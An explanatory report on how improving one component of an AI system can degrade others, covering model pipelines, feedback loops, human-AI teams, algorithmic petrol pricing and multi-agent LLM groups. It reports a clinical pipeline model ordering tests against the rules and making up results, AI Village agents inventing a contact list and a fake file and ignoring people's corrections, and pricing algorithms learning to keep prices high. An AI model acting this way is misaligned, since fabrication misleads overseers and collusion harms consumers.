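An AI system can be treated as a fixed network of models that pass their outputs in one direction. A model is upstream of the models that use its output, directly or through others, and those models are downstream of it. A self-defeating improvement occurs when a new version of an upstream model does better on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its own test, even after all the downstream models have been retrained to work with the new version. Each model's test data and error measure stay the same throughout.

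To find the cause, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

$$L(w) - L^{*} = \underbrace{L(w^{\dagger}) - L^{*}}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{L(w_H) - L(w^{\dagger})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(w) - L(w_H)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

*L* is the average loss on the downstream task, and *L*\* is the lowest loss any system could achieve. The other symbols are three downstream models that all receive the same upstream output. *w*† is the best model of any kind, *w*_H is the best model of the kind in use, and *w* is the model that training produces. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of the three parts.

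Upstream error increases when the upstream model's new output contains less of the information the downstream task needs. For example, a model that tells cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream model that identifies breeds from those representations would then get worse, and retraining it could not recover the lost differences.

Approximation error increases when the upstream model's output contains the needed information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the upstream model predicts the positions of points on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes of points with a straight line. An improved upstream model predicts positions closer to the true ones, but a straight line then separates the two classes less well than before.

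Estimation error increases when a good enough downstream model exists but training doesn't find it. In a similar illustration, the downstream model can draw curves, but the improved positions require a more complicated curve, and six training examples are too few to learn it.

More training data can reduce estimation error, and a more flexible downstream model can reduce approximation error. Reducing upstream error requires a different upstream model or an additional source of information.

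A downstream model may also depend on two upstream models, in which case part of the upstream error comes from how well the two complement each other. Wu and colleagues call this part the upstream compatibility error. Suppose the benefits office has two automatic checks for overpayments, and its scorer flags a claim if either check does. Out of 100 overpayments, the first check misses 15 and the second misses 10 different ones, so the scorer catches all 100. The supplier then improves the first check so that it misses only 10, but these are the same 10 the second check misses. The scorer now catches 90, and retraining it on the two checks' outputs cannot help, because neither output distinguishes the 10 missed overpayments from sound claims.

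Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that become identical after an update. In their other example, two upstream models make opposite errors, which the downstream model uses to reach a perfect result. An update then removes one model's errors, which also removes the information the downstream model was using.

### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested for self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. An upstream model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the images. Nearby objects shift more, so disparity gives distance. Two downstream models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians.

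The team trained one version of the upstream model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The upstream test measured disparity, so the second version counted as an improvement, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. The team then trained detectors of two designs separately for each version. The table gives average precision for 3D detection, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

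| Task and detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

Measured on a view from above, all four scores fell, including the last one, from 50.49 to 48.29.

The car detectors probably got worse because the new upstream model, although better within 20 metres, was worse beyond that, where most of the cars were. Distance is inversely proportional to disparity, so a small disparity error matters much more for distant objects. Suppose that, for some camera, the distance in metres is 400 divided by the disparity in pixels. A point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating it by one pixel puts the point about 0.3 metres too far away. A point 50 metres away has a disparity of 8 pixels,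 and the same error puts it about 7 metres too far away.

This doesn't explain the result for pedestrians, because that test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the new upstream model's noisier images of distant ones may have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. Wu and colleagues checked this by training the detectors only on nearby pedestrians. The detectors then scored higher with the new upstream model in every comparison. For example, Point-RCNN scored 34.20 instead of 30.53, and Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 instead of 44.10.

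The definition of a self-defeating improvement assumes downstream models are retrained in the usual way, so an organisation that can change its training data or method may still find a remedy. With the remedy used in this case, Frustum PointNet performed better than in the original system, but Point-RCNN reached 34.20, slightly below its original 34.42.

The new upstream model was better by the chosen measure, though a test of distance might have favoured the old one. The result is still relevant because suppliers also choose their own measures, which may not match what a customer needs. A stronger reason for caution is that the study used one collection of driving images and reported no error ranges, so the drops of about one point for cars are less convincing than the drop of nearly seven for pedestrians. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that upstream improvements often help downstream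 models in practice.

Their analysis assumes that no output affects an earlier model's data, so it leaves out feedback loops and systems that adapt to each other.

### Pipelines of language models

Many systems built from several language models have the same one-way structure. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes them as fixed networks in which each component sends its output to the next. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that builders cannot train such a system as a whole with the standard method for neural networks, because its components do not pass on the signals the method needs.

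Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the components depend heavily on each other. However, the experiments replaced or combined components without retraining the rest, so they do not test for self-defeating improvements in Wu and colleagues' strict sense.

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, used the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal illnesses. They divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the illness. After testing eight models on half of the cases, they combined the best model for each task: GPT-4o for ordering, GPT-4.1 for interpreting and Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis. On the other half, this "best of breed" system was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the top system, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two tasks and GPT-4o for the diagnosis.

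The best-of-breed system often failed when one model handed over to the next. GPT-4o sometimes stopped ordering tests too early, especially scans for pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which the rules did not allow, and made up the results. The best-of-breed system made up results in 165 of 1,190 cases, compared with 5 for the top system.

The choice of measure contributed to the problem. Bedi and colleagues chose the model that orders tests by how much of the medical guidelines it covered per test ordered, which favours models that order few tests. Across all the systems, this score had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis. GPT-4o was therefore the best model by a measure that mattered little to the next step. This mismatch is like the one between disparity and distance.

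Comparing one system with the best of many on the same cases exaggerates the gap between them. But the best-of-breed system was less accurate than 23 of the 25 other multi-model systems and 7 of the 8 single models, which is harder to attribute to chance. The cases came from one hospital, and suppliers have since released much newer models.

To isolate the effect of handovers, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran four-stage pipelines on mathematics problems and varied only whether each stage could see the original problem or had to rely on what earlier stages passed on. Accuracy differed by up to 40.5 percentage points. Rewriting the instruction for a single stage changed one model's accuracy loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points.

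Bu and colleagues also tried repairing pipelines in which one handover lost information. Giving the original problem to the stage after the handover worked better than giving it to the stage before, for all seven models on two sets of problems. On one set, giving it to the earlier stage made the whole pipeline do worse than it did with no repair, again for all seven models, even though that stage had more information than before. The team had proposed a rule to predict which stage would cause the loss, but it failed a test on new data, and they now recommend measuring one stage at a time.

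An update can also improve the average and still harm particular users. Systems that answer questions from documents often include a retriever, a program that finds passages for the language model to read. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) compared BM25, an older retriever based on matching words, with three newer ones on three sets of questions. In one comparison, BM25 placed a relevant passage in the top ten results for 1,600 of 3,452 questions, while the newer retriever did so for 2,959. But the newer retriever found no relevant passage in the top ten for 63 questions where BM25 had succeeded. Such failures are called negative flips. When only the first result counted, the newer retrievers failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded, depending on the retriever and the question set.

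For the benefits office, a negative flip could mean that the letter-writing assistant no longer finds a rule it used to find, even though it finds more rules overall. Giving the language model the results of both the old and the new retriever prevents negative flips in retrieval, but may double the amount of text the model has to process. When Irankhah and Arif merged the two lists and kept only ten passages, they got fewer negative flips but often lost some of the new retriever's gains.

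The format of an answer also matters if another program reads it. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested a sequence of commercial models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, running 900 test items 50 times on each. At the last model change, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under loose marking. A person might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

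Old prompts can cause further losses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied the common practice of updating the model in a pipeline without changing the prompt. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the assessments wrong that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3 got 21.8% of the assessments wrong that Llama 3.1 got right, so keeping Llama 3 would have been worse. With another prompt, updates caused much higher losses for nearly all the model families in the study.

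One proposed remedy, *Optimas* (2025), learns a separate score for each component. Each score is designed so that raising it also improves the system's final result. Builders can then improve one component at a time, with fewer runs of the whole system.

### Users of an output that nobody has registered

In all these experiments the researchers knew which components used which outputs, but an organisation may not. Sculley and colleagues describe undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's predictions without its maintainers knowing. This happens easily when the predictions are stored in files or logs that others can read, because engineers with a deadline use whatever data is convenient.

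Suppose a home inspection team copies the benefits office's risk scores from a log and visits every claimant with a score above 0.8. The office then discovers that its scores are too high. For example, only 60% of the claims that score 0.85 turn out to be overpayments. The office corrects the scores and lowers its own threshold to match, so its caseworkers receive the same claims as before. But the inspectors still use 0.8, so most of their visits stop. The office's tests would show only an improvement, because none of them covers the inspection team.

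A model that has learned from uncorrected scores can perform worse when those scores are corrected, because it has adjusted to their errors. Sculley and colleagues warn against building a model that learns to correct another model's output, and then a third that corrects the second. Eventually, improving any one of these models may make the whole system worse, so nobody can safely change any of them.

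The paper suggests restricting access to outputs, so that anyone who wants to use them has to ask. Another option is to give users a frozen copy of the output and update it only after they have tested the new version, but the frozen copy may become outdated and someone has to maintain both versions. These recommendations come from engineering experience, and the paper does not measure how common undeclared consumers are.

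### Google Flu Trends

A system can also depend on inputs it doesn't control. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It counted searches whose frequency had matched past figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its estimates appeared a week or two before the official ones.

For the week starting 13 January 2013, Google Flu Trends estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Before that season, Google Flu Trends' largest error for the United States had been 1.13 percentage points. It also put the season's peak three weeks too late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

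In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013) gave Google's explanation that heavy news coverage had led worried people to search for flu. The service had a filter for sudden increases in searches, but it was designed for increases lasting a few days, and this one lasted all season.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, called the evidence for this explanation "tenuous". The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and at the start of 2012 they were already about 65% above the CDC's. News coverage was probably at least as heavy during the bird flu outbreak of 2005–2006 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when the model performed relatively well.

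*The Parable of Google Flu*, an earlier article by the same researchers, suggested that changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Suggesting flu treatments to people who search for flu will increase searches for treatments even if no more people are ill. Such searches closely tracked the model's errors.

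*Performance of eHealth Data Sources in Local Influenza Surveillance* provides some independent support for the news explanation. It found that a peak in local news reports in spring 2009 coincided with a sharp rise in Google Flu Trends but not with a rise in flu cases. So news coverage could affect the estimates, though this does not show that it caused the much longer run of errors from 2011.

The two explanations are compatible. News coverage could have raised the peak in January 2013, while changes to the search engine could account for errors that lasted two years. Outsiders could not settle the question because Google kept the list of search terms secret. Copeland and colleagues' reason for the secrecy was that searches for one of the terms rose immediately when a newspaper published it in 2008.

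Retraining would have removed only part of the error. When Google's team retrained the same model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. A different statistical method reduced it to 5.82%, still above the official figure. Google adopted that method and a correction for news coverage, but Lazer and colleagues found that its estimate for the next season's peak was still about 30% too high. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks.

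If Lazer and colleagues are right, the search engine may have become more useful to searchers but a worse source of data on flu. The same company ran both systems, so a public body that takes data from another organisation has even less reason to expect a warning of such changes.

### When the next component is a person

People who work with a model also learn where it makes mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. Its developer replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she still trusts its predictions for them, even when they are wrong.

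To test the effect, Bansal and colleagues paid people to play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. A simulated AI adviser gave a recommendation for each object. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead work out the answer by other means, but this earned nothing, even though the answer was always correct. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

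After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players received an adviser that was right 85% of the time. If the new adviser made no new kinds of mistake, the players did better. But if it made mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly, they did worse than players whose adviser had not changed, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Before the update, a player who has learned when the adviser is wrong accepts 80 of 100 recommendations, all correct, and earns $3.20. Suppose the new adviser's 15 mistakes are all on objects where the player trusts it. If the player continues as before, 65 of the 80 accepted recommendations are right and 15 are wrong, and earnings fall to $0.20.

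The game was artificial, and its players could not judge the objects themselves, whereas a doctor or caseworker can often judge a case directly. But its design separates the effect of new mistakes from the effect of accuracy, which would be difficult in a hospital.

Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which equals 1 minus the rate of negative flips. They trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance, but compatibility was often low. For predicting deaths in hospital, the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model kept only 40% of the old one's correct answers. Most updates add much less data, so this result may overstate how incompatible a new model usually is with the old one.

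Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty during training for mistakes on cases that the old model got right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a moderate penalty reduced performance only a little, while a high one could reduce it much more. An office that leases its model can't add this penalty itself, but when it compares the two versions before the switch, it can show its caseworkers examples that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

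## Several adaptive systems that respond to one another

Many adaptive systems influence each other. Suppose the tax authority sends its risk score for each household to the benefits office, which sends its own scores back. Whenever either agency retrains its model, it changes the data the other will learn from next. If scores flowed only one way, the agency receiving them could at least retrain its model on a stable input.

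In the theory of repeated retraining, *D*(*θ*) stood for the records that arise when an organisation uses a model with parameters *θ*. With two agencies, A and B, each agency's records depend on both models:

$$D_A(\theta_A, \theta_B), \qquad D_B(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

If B's model never changed and the feedback was weak enough, A's model would eventually stop changing as A kept retraining. But B is retraining too, so the model that fits A's data this year may not fit next year's, even if A has changed nothing and the households are the same. A's retraining changes B's data in the same way, so B has no fixed target to learn either.

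*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research mostly ignores how adaptive systems respond to one another. Developers train a model on fixed data and score it on tests that stay the same as the model gets better at them. Once the model is in use, three kinds of adaptation occur.

- Behavioural adaptation happens when people change what they do. Junior radiologists who train with an AI system's annotations learn to look for what it marks, and senior ones lose skills they no longer practise. If the system then learns from their confirmations, its blind spots and theirs may converge.
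- Institutional adaptation happens when organisations change their rules or procedures. Employers who screen applicants by algorithm revise their hiring criteria, for example, and financial regulators have repeatedly changed their rules in response to algorithmic trading.
- Algorithmic adaptation happens when other AI systems retrain. Two shops' pricing programs, for instance, may each learn from the prices the other sets.

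These adaptations happen at different speeds. A developer can change a model in days, while new skills, procedures and laws take weeks to years. Trivedi and colleagues also claim that the more aggressively a system exploits past regularities, the faster others will adapt and make those regularities obsolete. Their position paper supports this claim with definitions and examples but includes no experiment of its own.

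### Two agencies that exchange scores

Suppose the benefits office and the tax authority each estimate the chance that a self-employed household has under-reported its income. An agency's deviation is how many percentage points its average estimate is above the true rate. Each agency checks households at random and retrains on the results, which halves its deviation every round. On its own, either agency would reduce a deviation of 2 points to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25.

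But each agency also treats the other's scores as evidence, which adds 0.6 of the other's deviation to its own. If *x* is the benefits office's deviation and *y* the tax authority's, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ y_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ y_t \end{pmatrix}$$

Two patterns of deviation are each multiplied by a constant factor every round, and these factors are the eigenvalues of the matrix. If both agencies are 1 point too high, each will be 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 points too high after the next round, so a shared deviation grows by 10% a round. If one agency is 1 point too high and the other 1 point too low, the factor is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the difference between them shrinks to a tenth of its size and changes sign each round.

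Any other starting point is a mixture of these two patterns. The table starts with a deviation of 2 points at the benefits office and none at the tax authority.

| Round | Benefits office, alone | Benefits office, exchanging scores | Tax authority, exchanging scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
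| 15 | 0.00 | 4.18 | 4.18 |

Two systems that are stable separately can be unstable together. In the first round, the benefits office sees exactly what it would have seen alone, so its staff could reasonably record that retraining had worked as expected. By the eighth round, its deviation is larger than at the start. The other agency's deviation, which began at zero, has also grown.

If the agencies pass on different shares, *b* and *c*, the larger eigenvalue is 0.5 + √(*bc*). Deviations can grow only if each agency influences the other. When *c* is zero, the eigenvalue is 0.5 and every deviation dies out. Either agency can also stop the growth by itself if it takes on less of the other's deviation. If the tax authority still took on 0.6 of the benefits office's deviation, the pair would be stable as long as the benefits office took on less than about 0.42 of the tax authority's. Better checking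 would also help. With both shares at 0.6, a shared deviation would shrink by 10% a round if both agencies' random checks left only 0.3 of a deviation instead of 0.5.

This linear model predicts whether a small deviation will grow but not where it will stop, because it assumes that the shares stay constant however large the deviation becomes. An average risk cannot exceed 100%, so real shares can't stay constant. Suppose each agency adds at most 6 points in response to the other's scores. A shared deviation would then grow until it reached 12 points and stay there, since half of 12, plus 6, is 12. An auditor would find two steady models that agreed with each other but were both 12 points too high.

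Thresholds also make the assumption of constant shares invalid. If the tax authority sends only a flag for households that score above 0.7, small deviations may have little effect until many scores cross 0.7 at once. If the agencies retrained in turn instead of together, the same shares would make a shared deviation grow by about 14% a round. An agency would rarely know its own share. It could estimate this share by training its model with and without the other agency's scores, but the estimate would hold only for the versions it compared.

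### Prediction models in one intensive care unit

Two models that act on the same people can affect each other without exchanging any data. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, using records of 130,000 critical care admissions from two hospital organisations, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the models estimated the risk of death or of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days of intensive care.

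The team varied how often doctors followed a model's warnings and how well the resulting treatment worked. For example, if doctors followed half of the warnings and treatment prevented 40% of the outcomes, a fifth of the correctly predicted outcomes would disappear from the records. To compare models, the team fixed sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom a model flags) at 90% and measured specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag).

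| Scenario | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once after use | Specificity | 9% to 39% |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney injury model has been in use | Specificity | 8% to 15% |
| Using both models at the same time | Effective accuracy of each | 1% to 28% |

Lower specificity means more false alarms. In a hypothetical unit where 900 of 1,000 patients survive, a mortality model with a specificity of 70% would wrongly flag 270 survivors. At 55% it would flag 405, leaving staff less time for the patients in danger.

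The invented clinic was affected by feedback from a single model that was retrained after use. In the next scenario, the mortality model's developers may never have used the kidney model, but their training data still contain its effects. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains this with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a model helps doctors prevent sepsis, it also prevents some deaths. A later mortality model learns from patients who had the warning signs but survived.

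When the hospital uses both models at once, they interfere with each other even though neither is retrained. Suppose both make predictions at eight in the morning, and a doctor then changes a patient's medicines because of the kidney model's warning. At nine, the mortality prediction is still based on the patient's earlier treatment. Mount Sinai recommends basing predictions on newly collected data, but says this can be costly or impractical.

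Some of the lost accuracy comes from successful treatment. When a patient survives because of the kidney warning, the mortality model's prediction of death counts as a mistake. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases from real errors. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked everywhere, and concluded that hospitals may have to record how they use their models. ACP Internist reports that they also advised developers to simulate an updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

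The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about doctors and treatments, and hospitals rarely know these details in advance. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. It is good evidence that one model can damage another through shared patients. But it simulated only one retraining, not a long series of updates in which each model keeps responding to the other, so it does not test the kind of growth in the two-agency calculation.

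### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms seldom reveal what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where stations must report their prices to a public database and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Such software learns from past prices, sales and costs, and from competitors' prices. When it changes a price, a rival's software may respond, and the first program then learns from that response.

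The researchers could not observe which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary of the same title. For each station, the team looked for abrupt changes in four signs of algorithmic pricing:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil
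- the response to local weather

For each sign, they found the week that best divided a station's record into a before and an after. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two signs had dividing weeks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, when, according to suppliers' promotional material, the software became widely available.

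A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its business was changing for some other reason. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts but should affect its margin only through adoption. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, as a sign of whether the brand's headquarters supported the software.

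On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The published paper found no increase in margins at stations with no nearby competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40% compared with markets where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad reported that in two-station markets, margins did not change when one station adopted but rose by 28% when both did. The size of the effect evidently depends on the version of the analysis, but both versions show the same pattern.

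A test of the software at one station in a two-station market would have shown no effect on the market's margins, because the effect appeared only when the second station also adopted it.

Where all stations had adopted, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This can keep prices high by making cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, earning €400 a day. One lowers its price by a cent and sells an extra 3,000 litres a day until its rival matches the cut. It earns €560 that day if the rival takes a full day to respond, but only about €359 if the rival takes an hour, which is less than the €400 it would have earned by leaving its price alone.

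A station might change its pricing because of a new manager or a new headquarters policy, and the method could wrongly count this as new software. Requiring two signs within four weeks makes such errors less likely but does not rule them out. The instrument has a similar weakness, because a brand that supported the software might have made other changes at the same time that affected margins.

Higher margins don't prove collusion, since software might raise them by charging more when drivers are less sensitive to price. But stations without competitors could have done the same, and their margins didn't rise, which counts against this explanation. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

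The most important objection here is that margins may have risen without two programs learning from each other's reactions. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two competitors used the same program, margins could have risen because of something built into it or because it drew on data from both. The study cannot separate these explanations because nobody outside the firms knows which station used which program.

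Simulations show that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high as they adapt to one another. Clark and Ershov cite experiments in which learning algorithms came to coordinate on high prices by temporarily punishing price cuts, though other combinations of algorithms increased competition. Trivedi and colleagues cite a newer experiment in which pricing agents built on language models also arrived at prices above the competitive level.

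### Groups of agents

Agents built on language models can influence one another through messages and shared files, without retraining. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call shared-understanding drift. As agents that work together keep adapting to each other, their common vocabulary, conventions and treatment of files gradually stop matching the facts or their assigned task. This can happen even when each agent reasons correctly from the information it has.

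Reid and colleagues distinguish shared-understanding drift from cascading failure, in which one agent's error passes down a chain, and from false consensus, in which agents discuss a question and agree on a wrong answer. Shared-understanding drift can start without an error and need not involve any decision. For example, two agents might start using "urgent" to mean claims with an angry letter attached, because each sees the other doing so.

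Their main example does start with an error. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Although people repeatedly told them there was no such list, the four agents searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, before a person stopped the search.

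The case is an anecdote, but a controlled experiment shows a similar process. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli formed groups of 24 agents. The program repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group.

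All the groups settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in their first choice.

To find out why, the team reduced the choice to two letters. Agents almost always kept their letter after a success and switched after a failure. By the third interaction, however, their responses were no longer symmetrical. After one pair of failed interactions, agents chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same failures with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Such asymmetries, repeated across the group, led it to favour one letter.

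The team then added agents to a group that had already settled on one letter. The newcomers always used the other letter, whatever their partners did. The whole group switched only if the newcomers exceeded a certain share, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. At the low end, one newcomer in a group of 50 would be enough. The original agents kept the same weights and instructions throughout, and changed their behaviour only because their recent interactions had changed.

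The models, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and the newcomers followed a fixed rule that an ordinary replacement agent would not. Nothing was at stake in the choice of letter either. Critics also argued that the models might have been repeating what they had read about such experiments in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents would still have had to adapt to the choices they encountered, and that the bias differed between models. This is fairly convincing for the bias, since memorised theory would predict that every letter is equally likely to win.

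Adding agents can change how a system behaves even if the new agents are the same as the existing ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in three games: paying into a common fund, using a limited resource, and contributing enough to prevent a joint loss. Agents copied strategies that had earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and welfare collapsed in all three games. In groups of four, cooperation survived better and welfare was substantially higher in the first two games, but not in the third. A successful trial with four agents would therefore not have reliably predicted how a service with 64 would perform.

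### Predicting a group from its members

Reid and colleagues conclude that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and that organisations should test the whole group over many rounds. Such testing is expensive because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents, and tests must be repeated because chance affects the results.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of tests of single agents. Researchers can put one agent in many situations, such as having 10%, 50% or 90% of its neighbours share a post, and record how often it shares the post too. They can then calculate what a large group would do, because an agent given the same prompt behaves the same in a test as in a group. Earlier work used this approach for majority-following, naming games and the spread of opinions, in groups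 where any agent could meet any other.

The experiment with letters suggests how both views can be right. A test of an agent with an empty memory would have shown no preference and so failed to predict the group's choice. A test that also covered the memories an agent was likely to have after two or three interactions would have revealed the asymmetry. To predict how a group will behave, a test has to include the situations that other agents will create.

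Trivedi and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee these situations when powerful systems enter a complex society. They argue that there are no records of situations that have never occurred, that people may change their behaviour in response to a prediction, and that there are too many combinations. This argument is persuasive for a whole economy, but much less so for ten copies of one agent with a fixed model and a narrow task. Even for those agents, a prediction holds only until someone replaces the model or the agents accumulate different memories.

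### When interaction corrects errors

So far, interaction has mostly made things worse, but people often connect systems so that one can catch the other's mistakes. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work in which debate between agents made their answers more factual, and other work in which agents gave up correct answers after hearing from other agents. In one task with seven agents and some misinformation, more connections between the agents made them agree faster but also made them more likely to agree confidently on something false.

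Combining agents' answers improves accuracy less when the agents make the same mistakes. If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and their unanimous answer looks more reliable than it is. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

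The two agencies could also use their exchange differently. Suppose that, instead of adding part of the other's deviation to its own, each agency averages the two estimates and then halves the remaining deviation through its random checks:

$$x_{t+1} = y_{t+1} = 0.5 \times \frac{x_t + y_t}{2}$$

The eigenvalues are now 0.5 and 0. Any difference between the agencies disappears in one round, but a deviation they share shrinks as fast as it would without the exchange, because only the random checks can remove it. If the benefits office starts 2 points too high and the tax authority starts at zero, both are 0.5 points too high after one round. The benefits office has improved faster than it would have alone, while the tax authority has become slightly less accurate.

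Competition may not correct bad behaviour, even if users and regulators abandon systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as when partners deal with each other repeatedly, can recognise each other, and can punish bad behaviour before the damage builds up. Petrol stations on the same road meet these conditions well. If the collusion explanation is right, the stations learned to cooperate with each other, and drivers paid higher prices as a result.

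Several of the controls Reid and colleagues recommend aim to keep errors independent or bring in outside evidence. Agents can give their first answers without seeing the others', and an organisation can use models from different suppliers, label agent-generated files, and regularly check shared facts against an external source. Using different suppliers has limits, since the agents in the AI Village came from more than one company and still spent four days looking for the list.

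## Detecting drift in a system that is in use

To detect drift, staff have to decide what to measure, and no single measurement responds to every kind of change. The hypothetical benefits office could monitor five things.

| What the office watches | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that reach the scorer | A new mix of claimants, or a change in the document reader | A new law that alters the correct answers, or a change inside the scorer |
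| Outputs, such as the share of claims flagged | A change in the scorer, its threshold or its inputs, without showing which | Errors that move from one group to another while the total stays the same |
| Confirmed outcomes | Any loss of accuracy, including from concept drift | Claims that nobody checks, and recent claims if answers come late |
| Versions of connected systems | Updates that suppliers announce | Silent updates, and changes in people |
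| Outputs on a fixed set of test cases | A change in any component that the test runs through | New kinds of claim, new rules and hurried caseworkers |

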